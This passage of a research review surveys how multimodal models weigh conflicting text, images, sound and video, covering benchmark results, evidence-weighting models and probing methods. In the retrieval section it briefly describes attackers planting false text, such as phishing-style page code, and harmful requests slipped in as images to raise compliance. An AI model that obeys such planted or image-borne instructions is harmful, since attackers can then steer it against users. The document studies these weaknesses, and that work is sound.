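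| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 74.4% | 86.8% | 80.8% | 40.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 67.6% | 82.7% | 67.6% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 74.1% | 40.5% | 80.2% | 50.5% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59.4% | 57.2% | 60.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2% | 37.4% | 70.2% | 3.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7% | 47.7% | 77.4% | 6.4% |
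| GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 52.1% | 80.3% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 18.0% | 49.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6% | 3.2% | 29.1% | 1.0% |

The ratio is above 50% in 23 of the 40 cases, and the three LLaVA-NeXT models account for ten of those. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o followed the image more often than the text on all four tasks. These results show a strong text preference in some models, especially on mathematics, but not in multimodal models generally.

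Wrong text greatly reduced the weaker models' accuracy. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs fell from 79.5% to 28.7%, while Claude Sonnet's rose from 66.9% to 68.2%. Qwen2-VL-7B lost nearly 35 points on photographs even though its text preference ratio was only 29%. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so it can greatly understate the loss of accuracy.

A high ratio can be appropriate. When the text is correct and the model's image-only answer differs from it, the image-only answer is usually wrong, and the model is right to follow the text. The important thing is that the model distinguishes correct text from wrong text. Claude Haiku barely did so on photographs, where its ratio was 87% for correct text and 83% for wrong text.

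Deng and colleagues suggest that text preference comes from an imbalance in training data. Suppose a model trains on N text-only examples and M multimodal ones, and ε measures the mismatch between the two kinds of data. Their upper limit on the expected loss for text contains the term

M ÷ (N + M) × ε

and the limit for multimodal inputs contains

N ÷ (N + M) × ε

With nine text examples for every multimodal one, these terms are 0.1ε and 0.9ε, so the guarantee for multimodal inputs is much weaker. But an upper limit doesn't determine the actual loss, and a higher loss on multimodal inputs doesn't by itself determine which source a model follows. The argument makes a preference for text plausible, but it doesn't predict how large the preference should be or explain why Claude Sonnet doesn't have it.

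*Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys a larger literature and concludes that text often dominates. It examines modality collapse, in which a model uses one modality so little that a system without it does about as well. The survey attributes this to predictable questions, model design, training on whole-image captions instead of finer detail, and tasks that don't need both modalities. In one experiment it cites, masking the text made a model much worse at following navigation instructions, but masking all the visual tokens did not.

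Much of this evidence comes from older models and from tests that remove or mask an input. It suggests that models underuse images, but it is only indirect evidence of what they do when a caption contradicts the photograph.

### Models that follow the image

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images from five datasets with false captions, such as a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked four models of about 7 billion parameters either what was in the image or what the caption said. Every question therefore had a right answer, and a model could fail by relying on the image too much or too little.

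InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when they had to report the caption than when they had to report the image, so they were biased towards the image. LLaVA-1.5 tended to follow the caption on two of the datasets. Qwen2.5-VL was fairly balanced except on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it often gave the caption's answer to questions about the image. Photographs in those datasets are only 32 pixels wide, so the model may have followed the caption because the image contained too little detail.

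Deng and colleagues never asked a model to report what the text said when the image contradicted it, so their test could not have detected an excessive preference for images. Hua and colleagues' captions are short and artificial, though, and few people need a model to repeat a caption they have just supplied.

### The same passage as text and as an image

Photographs and sentences also differ in how directly they give an answer. The model can read "bus" in the caption but has to recognise the tram in the photograph. Lee and colleagues removed most of this difference by presenting the passages as images of printed text, which three models they checked could transcribe almost perfectly.

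One study tested when a model would follow a passage over its own parametric knowledge. To establish what each of the 13 models believed, the researchers first asked it every question five times in multiple-choice form, with no passage, and kept a question only if all five answers agreed. If the model chose "none of the above" each time, they asked for its own answer. They then selected a passage that contradicted the model's belief, whether or not that belief was true.

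The questions came from two datasets. ConflictQA has 9,544 questions with contradicting passages written by a language model. NQ-SWAP has 4,746 passages from a question-answering dataset, each with the original answer replaced by another name or number. Because models differ in what they have learned, each was tested on a different set of questions. On ConflictQA, the sets ranged from 589 questions for LLaVA-v1.6-34B to 4,049 for GPT-4o, so comparisons between models are less exact than comparisons within one model.

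With the passage supplied, each model answered three times. The external-source following rate (EFR) is the share of questions on which all three answers match the passage:

EFR(x) = |{i : all three answers to question i match the passage}| ÷ |D|

Here x is the form of the passage and |D| is the number of questions. The image-over-text gap G compares the rates for images and text:

G = [EFR(image) − EFR(text)] ÷ [EFR(image) + EFR(text)] × 100

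It runs from −100, where the model only ever follows text, to +100, where it only ever follows images. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ConflictQA, the published figures imply that the model followed the passage on 53.3% of questions when it came as an image and on 21.3% when it came as text:

G = (53.3 − 21.3) ÷ (53.3 + 21.3) × 100 = 32.0 ÷ 74.6 × 100 ≈ 43

The same passages were two and a half times as likely to override the model's belief when presented as images rather than as text. This shows that the model was inconsistent, but not necessarily that it was more accurate with text, because in some cases the passage was true and the model's belief was false.

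In a second experiment, the model received two passages at once, one as text and one as an image, supporting different answers. Lee and colleagues used only questions on which the model's belief was correct, so both passages supported wrong answers, and a model that answered correctly from memory would follow neither. They also showed each passage in both forms, so that a more persuasive passage wouldn't favour one form. The table shows G for seven of the 13 models. A positive value means that the model favoured the image.

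| Model | ConflictQA, one passage | ConflictQA, image then text | ConflictQA, text then image | NQ-SWAP, one passage | NQ-SWAP, image then text | NQ-SWAP, text then image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 79.4 | 84.6 | 22.6 | 4.3 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 63.4 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 4.4 | −19.1 | −14.7 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.6 | −38.2 | 79.3 | 13.0 | −55.5 | 10.9 |
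| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.3 | −19.4 | 65.6 | 5.5 | −11.9 | 17.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.3 | −93.0 | 58.8 | 3.4 | −47.3 | 21.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −5.3 | −81.6 | −85.7 | −9.8 | −31.4 | −43.3 |

With one passage, nine of the 13 models favoured the image on each dataset, but most of these preferences were small. On ConflictQA, eight models had gaps of less than five in either direction, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and perhaps GPT-5.4 had a preference large enough to be a concern.

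The order of the passages mattered much more. Reversing it changed the sign of G for eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-SWAP. In seven of the eight reversals on ConflictQA and five of the six on NQ-SWAP, the model favoured whichever passage came last, although Lee and colleagues call the preferred modality "essentially arbitrary". When both passages had the same form, the gaps on ConflictQA stayed within about 20 points, which suggests that order matters most when the forms differ.

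Other models favoured the same source in all six conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image, and both LLaVA models favoured the text. Reversing the order changed the preferred source on 4% of individual ConflictQA questions for Claude and 67% for OmniVinci, another omni-modal model.

The exact number of sign changes is slightly uncertain. OmniVinci is one of the six models counted on NQ-SWAP, but its gap only moved from 0.9 to −0.8. The published results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on that dataset are also inconsistent. With the image first, the gap is +33.1 but the difference between the rates at which the model follows each input is −20.2 points, though both should have the same sign. If the difference is correct, the count is seven. For GPT-4o on ConflictQA with the image first, a gap of 4.4 and a difference of 15 points would require the two rates to add up to 341%. These errors don't affect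 the overall finding that order matters.

Gaps were generally larger on ConflictQA than on NQ-SWAP, perhaps because ConflictQA's paired passages differ throughout. In NQ-SWAP, 97.9% of the pairs Lee and colleagues compared were identical once they had hidden the answers. Colouring all the text in the image red or the whole background yellow made little difference to the gap, but highlighting only the words that contained the answer changed it substantially.

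### Do models trust text over images?

The claim that multimodal models trust text over images combines an observation with an explanation of it. Its steps are:

1. When a text and an image support different answers, models usually give the text's answer.
2. They do so across a wide range of models and tasks.
3. The text and the image in these tests are equally strong evidence.
4. So models give text extra weight because it is text.

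Many open-weight models tend to follow the text when it conflicts with an image. Some of the best evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who tested four such models on conflicting images and texts. The models were about equally accurate with either source alone, scoring 83–87% with the images and 86–88% with the texts. Given both, three of the models followed the text on about 55% of questions and the image on 30–33%. The fourth, Qwen3-VL-8B, followed the image on 47% and the text on 42%.

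Models do not always favour text over images. Claude Sonnet favoured images in Deng and colleagues' test, as did InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision in Hua and colleagues' test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Lee and colleagues' test. A single model's preference can also vary. LLaVA-OneVision favours images over short captions, but it was one of the three models that followed the text in Pan and colleagues' test.

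Premise 3 is the hardest to establish, because equal accuracy doesn't mean equally strong evidence. A model may answer "tram" from a photograph with 60% confidence and "bus" from a caption with 99% confidence, and both answers count as matching their source. Pan and colleagues showed how much this can matter by blurring the images. Qwen3-VL's accuracy with the image alone fell from 85% to 65%, but the share of conflicts in which it followed the image fell from 47% to 3%.

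Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. They measure a model's preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by that of the image's answer. A positive value favours the text. They first measure these log-odds with no evidence (π₀), then with the text alone and with the image alone. The change each source causes is its evidence, e_T for text and e_V for the image. They then predict the preference when the model receives both:

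s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

The weights β_T and β_V are the same for every question in a dataset. They are equal if the model treats both sources evenly, and β_T is larger if the model is biased toward text as a modality.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights for four small open-weight models using conflicts in which at most one source was damaged. They then used those weights to predict the models' preferences when both sources were damaged. The formula explained 80–86% of the variation for three models and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule that always follows the more confident source did much worse, so the models seem to combine evidence from both sources instead of following just one. The weights also predicted preferences about as well when the researchers switched from blur and random words to blacked-out pixels and less relevant passages.

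With undamaged inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. Many of the conflicting passages came from Deng and colleagues' benchmark, so this bears directly on the "blind faith in text" they described. Qwen3.5-4B gave text only about two thirds of the weight it gave images. On questions about real-world scenes, however, the text evidence was 2.88 times as strong. Multiplying that strength by the model's weight for text gives 2.88 × 0.675 ≈ 1.9 in favour of the text, which the model mostly followed. On scanned documents, the product was 1.44 × 0.661 ≈ 0.95, and the model leaned towards the image.

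The conclusion therefore holds for some models but not in general. Of the four, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text somewhat more weight than images on most datasets, Gemma 3 weighted them about equally, and Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave images clearly more weight. These results come from the probabilities of two candidate answers in small models, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

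Lee and colleagues call modality preference an artefact of the evaluation setup. Differences between the tests explain part of their disagreement with Deng and colleagues, who mostly used photographs, figures, scans and screenshots, from which a model has to extract the answer. The answer is as plain in a printed passage as in typed text, so it makes sense that text would lose its advantage when the picture contains the same sentences. The effect of input order also varies between studies, which suggests that the setup matters. Putting the text first made Phi-3.5 follow it more often in Deng and colleagues' test, but made most of the order-sensitive models in Lee and colleagues' test follow it less.

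But a model's preference for text or image is not purely an artefact of the test. If it were, every model should show the same preference on the same materials, yet Claude and LLaVA show opposite ones. The weights that Barua and colleagues measured for each model and dataset also stayed stable when the kind of damage changed. Lee and colleagues themselves reversed Qwen2.5-VL's preference by changing only how it received its images, which suggests that the preference depends partly on the model's own processing.

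The difference between photographs and printed text also doesn't fully explain which source a model prefers. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) tested six open-weight models with printed arithmetic problems and real charts. They damaged one source at a time and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other. With arithmetic, five of the six models moved further when the text was damaged. With a chart and a contradicting report, all six moved further when the chart was damaged. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash showed the same pattern with charts.

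Replacing each chart with a picture of a plain table didn't reverse the result, so the bars and axes weren't the cause. However, the tasks also differed in that the chart and report addressed the same question, while the arithmetic image and text contained two unrelated problems, neither of which was the right one to solve. The amount of damage was only roughly matched, although the pattern remained after adjusting for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy. The results are good evidence that a preference measured on one task may not hold on another.

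When text and image disagree, models generally seem to follow whichever gives stronger evidence. This is often the text, because it states the answer outright. Models also differ in their bias toward one source or the other, and the order of the inputs can have a larger effect than either the strength of the evidence or this bias.

### Answering from retrieved documents

Many systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and giving the results to a model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The results may include web text, scanned pages and photographs, and some will be out of date. Suppose a user asks when the last tram leaves, and the system finds a typed timetable that gives 23:40 and a photograph of a notice at the stop that gives 22:15. The right answer depends on which is more recent and whether it applies that day. The model's answer may also depend on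 whether the software converts the notice to text and which document it puts last.

Lee and colleagues compared text and image versions of passages on 170 questions, each with one passage that contained the answer. That passage appeared either alone or among nine irrelevant text passages. Models often overlook useful passages in the middle of a long input, and supplying the passage as an image reduced this problem. When the passage was in the middle, the image version raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for word overlap with the reference answer by 6.6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest turning important passages into images to draw attention to them. But the useful passage was the only image in the input, so it may have stood out for that reason alone. A real system doesn't know in advance which passage is useful, and the benefit might disappear if it turned all of them into images.

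Retrieved text can also mislead a model without contradicting the image. Deng and colleagues gave models passages that a search engine had ranked as relevant to the question but that were unrelated to the image. With the top-ranked passage, Molmo-7B-D's text preference ratio was over 10%, and it fell as the passages became less relevant to the question. Retrieval systems select passages for this relevance, so they will tend to supply the most harmful distractions.

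An attacker may also plant the false text. The web-page task imitates a phishing site whose code names a different brand from the one on screen. The altered code reduced Molmo-7B-D's accuracy from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 89%. Preferring images would not be a safe fix, because an attacker can edit a picture too. Lee and colleagues found that three open-weight models complied with harmful requests more often when the requests appeared in images instead of text, by about 7 percentage points on average.

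When the sources conflict and nothing settles which is right, the system should report both times and say where each came from. Most of the preference tests can't give credit for this. Ghosh and colleagues' prompt requires a single answer, and the text preference ratio leaves out any answer that matches neither source. Benchmarks that test for it suggest that models often fail to detect the contradiction. *Clash* (2025) reports substantial weaknesses in recognising conflicts between text and images, and *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* found that models handled conflicts between two texts or two images well but had much more trouble with conflicts across modalities. *When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) introduced a benchmark for contradictory evidence in retrieval systems. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it scores abstention as well as accuracy.

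## When sound and picture disagree

Sound and picture can differ without either being wrong. A video of a tram with a dog barking on the soundtrack may be accurate, because the dog could be behind the camera, whereas a caption that reads "bus" under a photograph of a tram is wrong. Researchers can therefore ask "What do you see?" and "What do you hear?" about the same clip and test whether each answer comes from the right stream. The correct answers here are "a tram" and "a dog". A model fails if it reports hearing a tram bell, because there is no bell on the soundtrack.

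Sound and video share a timeline, unlike a photograph and its caption, so they can mismatch in timing as well as in meaning. They mismatch in meaning when the sound comes from something other than what the video shows, and in timing when the right sound comes at the wrong moment. If a tram's doors close on screen and the thud follows two seconds later, every sound in the clip is an expected one, and a model can detect the error only by comparing the two streams.

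### The first tests

Later work relies heavily on two datasets from 2024. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,302 yes-or-no questions about 2,136 videos, 1,030 of which have their sound replaced with sound from another video. Some questions ask whether something audible is also visible, others whether something visible is making a sound, and the rest whether sound and picture match. A fourth task is to write a caption.

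Half the right answers are "yes", so guessing gives 50%. The best of six models scored 58.5% on what was visible, 61.3% on what was making a sound and 60.1% on whether sound and picture matched. Video-LLaMA answered "yes" almost every time. Sound sometimes lowered accuracy. OneLLM scored 53.7% on what was visible when it received both sound and video, but 76.5% with the video alone. Kim and colleagues point out that Video-LLaMA and PandaGPT were trained without any audio, so these results are weak evidence about models built to process sound.

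The second dataset, CMM, comes from Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*. It has 1,200 samples, each with one question about something present and one about something absent, and two scores:

perception accuracy = correct "yes" answers ÷ questions whose answer is "yes"

hallucination resistance = correct "no" answers ÷ questions whose answer is "no"

Perception accuracy and hallucination resistance don't mean much separately. On one part of the test, GroundingGPT scored 99.5% on the first and 1% on the second because it answered "yes" to nearly every question.

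In one part of CMM, the picture suggests a sound that isn't there. For example, a hammer is in view but nobody uses it, and the question is whether the model heard hammering. In another part, the sound suggests something that isn't visible, such as lightning when there is thunder. Gemini 1.5 Flash resisted 86.5% of the false suggestions from sound but only 36.5% of those from the picture. All six models that accept both inputs were worse at resisting false suggestions from the picture.

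This pattern is called visual dominance, a tendency to answer questions about sound from the picture. But a model that is bad at recognising sounds could also get these scores, because it would have to guess from the picture even if it gave both streams equal weight. When Leng and colleagues gradually blurred the video in one example, the false "yes" about the sound became less likely, so the picture was at least partly responsible there.

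### Swapping the sound

In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (November 2025), Chen, Chakka and colleagues introduced MMA-Bench, which tests this more directly. They started with 20,371 YouTube clips from AudioSet, a public collection of labelled sounds, and removed sound classes that were ambiguous or had no visible source. Qwen2.5-Omni then put each remaining clip through four yes-or-no checks, and people reviewed the 1,102 that passed. This left 658 clips in 49 classes, and each clip has one clear sound from a visible source.

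The researchers then copied each clip and replaced the copy's sound with that of a different event, so a church bell might swing on screen while a dog barks. Each of the resulting 1,316 clips comes with two questions, one about which class best describes the picture and one about which best describes the sound. The model receives both the picture and the sound for each question.

| Model | Picture question, matched | Picture question, swapped sound | Sound question, matched | Sound question, swapped sound |
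|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 95.3% | 60.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.7% | 91.9% | 57.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9% | 94.1% | 59.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9% | 83.7% | 57.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7% | 58.7% | 46.6% | 25.2% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4% | 36.1% | 36.1% | 18.5% |
| ChatBridge | 51.6% | 54.7% | 41.6% | 7.1% |
| PandaGPT | 28.8% | 29.8% | 13.1% | 1.2% |

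All these models are now old. Chen and colleagues studied four of them closely. Qwen2.5-Omni and VideoLLaMA2 lost 18 to 21 points on both questions, apparently because they used both streams but failed to ignore the irrelevant one. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT answered almost as if there were no sound track. They kept their accuracy on the picture, but their accuracy on the sound fell to between 1% and 4%, about the level of guessing.

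The second pattern is much clearer in Gemini than in PandaGPT, which could barely do the task on matched clips. The other models don't divide cleanly between the two patterns either, so the patterns are probably two ends of a range. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost under three points on the picture, as in the second pattern, but was still right about the sound as often as Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen3-Omni lost nine points on the picture and 43 on the sound.

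### Silence, black frames and misleading text

The matched clips can't show how well a model recognises sounds, because Chen and colleagues chose clips in which the source is visible. A model could name the sound of a church bell just by recognising the bell. They therefore replaced the sound with silence in one test and the picture with black frames in another. In two further tests they left the clips alone and added text, either a false caption before the question, such as "Vehicle" for a clip with no vehicle, or 10,000 random tokens after it. Qwen2.5-Omni has the most complete published results:

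| Condition | Picture question | Sound question |
|---|---|---|
| Matched clip | 76.7% | 46.6% |
| Swapped sound | 58.7% | 25.2% |
| Silence | 71.5% | 54.4% |
| Black frames | 45.3% | 33.7% |
| False caption | 37.8% | 12.0% |
| 10,000 irrelevant tokens | 63.7% | 34.8% |

Qwen2.5-Omni scored higher at naming the sound in silent clips (54.4%) than in matched clips (46.6%). In silent clips, "accuracy" means naming the sound that the picture suggests, so a model that reported the silence would score zero. The 54.4% is the audio counterpart of a mirage. The paper's text mistakenly gives the matched score, 46.6%, for silent clips. Its figure of 59.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on silent clips also equals that model's matched score, so it may be the same mistake.

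Silence lowered scores on the picture question less, by about five points for Qwen2.5-Omni and about one for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT. With black frames, most models became much worse at naming the sound, though VideoLLaMA2 improved slightly. Qwen2.5-Omni still named the missing picture correctly 45.3% of the time, presumably by inferring it from the sound.

False captions hurt the performance of Qwen2.5-Omni and PandaGPT more than swapped sound did. Chen and colleagues conclude that text outweighs both sound and picture. However, the caption may simply be stronger evidence than the clip, as may also be the case with typed text and photographs.

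The random tokens don't support any answer, so they test distraction rather than conflict. They lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score by 13 points on questions about the picture and 12 on questions about the sound, and the scores of VideoLLaMA2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite also fell. PandaGPT was left out because it accepts only about 400 tokens. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on mismatched clips recovered much of the performance it had lost to swapped sound and false captions.

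### Newer models and people

Newer models still often report sounds that aren't there. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested six models on videos of accidents, such as skiing crashes and breaking objects, that strongly suggest a particular noise. They muted some clips and gave others the sound of a different video. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly reported sound in every original clip, but identified only 13.4% of the muted clips as silent and detected 18.3% of the swaps. Qwen3-Omni identified none of the muted clips but detected 37.3% of the swaps, the highest share of the six models. The models seldom reported silence when a clip had sound. The accidents were chosen to be a hard case, so these detection rates are probably lower than they would be for everyday video.

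*C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, August 2026) requires more reasoning. It has about 3,400 questions built from 25 templates. Some require a model to combine evidence from several inputs, and others contain a deliberate contradiction. In one example, a man drops a television because he loses his grip, while a voice says he tripped over a toolbox. The question asks for the actual cause. Each sample starts with a real video, image or recording. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the question and a description of the missing parts, and other models generated those parts from the description as speech, sounds or images. Models answer in free text, and Qwen3-Omni marks the answers.

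Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 73.2%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 72.5%. Qwen3-Omni, the best open model, scored 44.0%. People scored 88.6%, but this comparison is rough. Three people divided 250 questions between them, with one person answering each question, while the models' scores cover the full set. The researchers also spread the 250 questions across levels of difficulty, so the mix of difficulty differs from the full set. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that using Gemini to write the questions may give Gemini models an advantage.

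Contradictions weren't especially hard for the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Weighted by number of questions, its published scores average about 74% on the contradictions and 73% on the questions that only require combining evidence, while Qwen3-Omni's average about 43% and 57%. The two groups contain different questions, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of conflict exactly, but it suggests that Gemini's remaining errors on C3PO have more to do with general difficulty than with contradictions.

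The kind of contradiction matters more than the number of modalities. Ten open models averaged 61.6% on a template in which the sample includes an explicit disclaimer about the misleading evidence, such as a statement that a ruler is only illustrative. They averaged 5.5% on a template in which a voice confidently gives the wrong cause for a visible event. The first template also includes a still image that can resolve the conflict between sound and video, while the second has only the two conflicting streams.

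### Poor recognition of sound

Some apparent visual dominance comes from models being worse at recognising sounds than pictures. *AVI-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 14 tasks and found that most were weaker with sound than with pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, scored 43.0% at naming several sounds in one recording and 59.4% at naming several things in one picture. People scored 86.3% and 94.8%. With very simple artificial material, Gemini scored 29.5% on sounds and 62.7% on pictures, while people scored 86.1% and 92.3%. These tasks contain no conflict, so the picture can't have overridden the sound.

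AVI-Bench also includes yes-or-no questions like those in AVHBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.4% when the sound might suggest something that wasn't visible, and 80.8% when the picture might suggest a sound. Nine of the ten highest-scoring models did better on the first kind. People scored 97.0% and 99.5%, though only six took part and they could replay the clips as often as they liked.

The benchmark's results on matching sound and picture should be interpreted cautiously. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 78.4%, but it scored 49.6% when Chen and colleagues ran it on AVHBench's matching questions. Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, also found VideoLLaMA 2 close to chance on AVHBench. The difference of nearly 29 points for Qwen2.5-Omni suggests that the choice of clips or the wording of the prompt strongly affects scores.

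In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to tell whether errors come from poor recognition or from interference by the picture. They wrote questions about 500 film clips and put one false detail in some of the questions, such as a loud drumbeat where the film has a gentle string melody. Every question included options for rejecting a false detail about the picture or the sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 94.0% of the false details about pictures and 48.6% of those about sounds. It also wrongly rejected true details, and answered only about half of the questions without a false detail correctly. Seven of eight open models rejected at most 16.2% of the false details about pictures and 6.6% of those about sounds.

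Nguyen and colleagues then removed the video and repeated the questions about sound. If the picture had been interfering with the models' use of sound, their scores should have improved. Qwen3-Omni improved by 14.4 points, but six of the other open models changed by one point or less, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 got worse. This suggests that the picture wasn't the main obstacle for most of these models. Poor sound recognition can't be the whole explanation either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro missed most of the silences in Wen and colleagues' test, and noticing silence doesn't require telling one sound from another.

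### When the sound wins

Not all models favor the picture over the sound. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) swapped the sound of videos and examined nine models' descriptions of them. Qwen2.5-Omni often mentioned both the event on screen and the one in the audio. MiniCPM-o and VideoLLaMA2.1 more often mentioned only what was visible. Ola-7B mentioned only the sound in 17 of 46 cases.

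Speech can override the picture even in the strongest models. In one C3PO video, a rider comes down a sandy slope on a board. The nose of the board digs into the sand and throws the rider forward, while a voice says that the front of the board snapped off. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the snapped board as the cause of the fall, although the board is visibly intact. On C3PO's template for acoustic scenes that don't match the picture, the researchers attributed 52% of the open models' failures to relying on the sound and 6% to relying on the image.

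*SVHalluc* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if speech matches a video, also found that they tend to assume it does. This fits the earlier results for text and images, because a spoken sentence states its claim as plainly as a typed one. A model has to recognise a bark or a bell, and the picture is often a good guide to what the sound probably is. "Visual dominance over sound" therefore fairly describes how many models treat ordinary noises, but not how they treat speech.

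### The right sound at the wrong time

Few studies isolate timing in models that answer questions. *AV-SyncBench* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates timing from meaning in 38,390 samples, but the five systems it tests extract features for other programs rather than answering questions themselves. AVHBench and MMA-Bench don't test timing.

Wen and colleagues also ran the most direct test. They moved the sound of their accident videos earlier or later and asked models whether it was in sync, early or late.

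| Model | Correct on original videos | Correct on shifted videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9% | 46.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Omni | 35.9% | 26.8% |
| Ming-flash-omni 2.0 | 54.2% | 20.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 83.8% | 13.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100% | 1.4% |

Qwen3-Omni judged all the original videos to be in sync, but it said the same of 98% of the shifted ones, so its perfect score on the originals doesn't show that it can detect timing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most sensitive to timing, but it misjudged 45% of the in-sync videos. On a second set of videos, it did better with larger shifts, as expected of a model that compares sound and picture. Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o missed large shifts as well as small ones.

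The low number of frames the models receive explains only part of the problem. According to *FATE* (2026), Qwen3-Omni samples video twice a second, so it can't resolve very small differences in timing. But it also missed 98% of two-second shifts, which span four frames. Its position numbers mark time in steps much shorter than two seconds, so the input contains enough information to detect such a shift.

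A second test uses *DAVE* (2025), a benchmark made from first-person videos of everyday activities, many of them in kitchens. Each clip shows four actions and has an unrelated sound added to it. The model must identify which action was taking place when that sound played. *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding* (Jeong, Kim and Ro, 2026) shifted the sound track by 4, 8 or 16 seconds, so that the added sound coincided with a different action. OmniVinci chose the new correct answer in 22.7–29.4% of cases and the old one in 34.3–38.0%. With four actions and "none of the above" to choose from, random guessing would pick each answer 20% of the time.

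Jeong and colleagues conclude that the model makes limited use of timing. That is probably right, but the test doesn't isolate timing completely, because they shifted the whole sound track, including the noises of the original actions. If the added sound originally played while someone was chopping vegetables, it still plays over the chopping noise after the shift, though the video now shows something else. A model that matched the chopping noise to the chopping would have a sensible reason to choose the old answer. Shifting only the added sound would avoid this problem.

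Speech can describe events that are not on screen at that moment, because people often talk about what they have just done or are about to do. SVHalluc tests whether models can tell if a narrated event is on screen while the speaker describes it or at some other time. The open models did about as well as guessing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better. Ordinary benchmarks can miss such differences. *SyncRA* (2026) found that models with similar total scores on video questions could differ greatly in whether their answers changed when the sound accompanying a moment changed.

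## Whether the model registers the evidence it ignores

If a model answers "bus" when the photograph shows a tram, the evidence may never have reached the language model in usable form, perhaps because the encoder lost the detail or the connector passed on vectors that the language model couldn't interpret. This lost-evidence explanation differs from the unused-evidence explanation, in which the evidence arrived but the answer didn't follow it. A better encoder would do little to fix the second problem.

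When a model is shown a photograph of a tram with a caption that says "bus" and it answers "bus", the visual evidence may have been lost or may have gone unused. If it was lost, nothing inside the language model should distinguish a photograph of a tram from one of a bus, and the model should still fail when the caption is removed. If it went unused, "tram" should be detectable in the model's internal states while it writes "bus", and weakening the caption's influence should make the model answer "tram".

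Behaviour by itself gives some indication of whether models register the evidence they ignore. Pan and colleagues' models did well with the images alone, so they could usually have used the image when they followed a false text. With sound, even the best models often fail to name what is in a recording when nothing contradicts it, so some of the evidence in the recording is probably lost. A model may also take both the photograph and the caption into account, without ignoring either, and give the caption's answer because the caption is stronger evidence, as in Barua and colleagues' formula.

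### Looking inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. At each layer, the model has a vector h for every token. The simplest common probe is a logistic regression:

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here y is the property of interest, such as "the question contradicts the photograph". The researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. If the probe works on new examples, h contains information related to y, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with y, such as the wording of the question, so its accuracy means little without a baseline trained on the text alone.

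The logit lens requires no training. It takes a vector from an intermediate layer and applies the model's last step to it, which turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. If the vector for a stretch of sound decodes to "drill", information about the sound of a drill has probably reached the language model. If it decodes to nonsense, the information may still be there in a form that the last step can't decode.

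Researchers also compare attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. These weights are easy to add up by modality, but a small weight on an informative token can matter more than a large weight on an uninformative one.

Blocking attention provides stronger evidence because it is an experiment. Researchers zero out the attention from the answer's tokens to one modality in chosen layers and change nothing else. If the answer changes, the blocked connection was affecting it.

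### Sounds missing from the description

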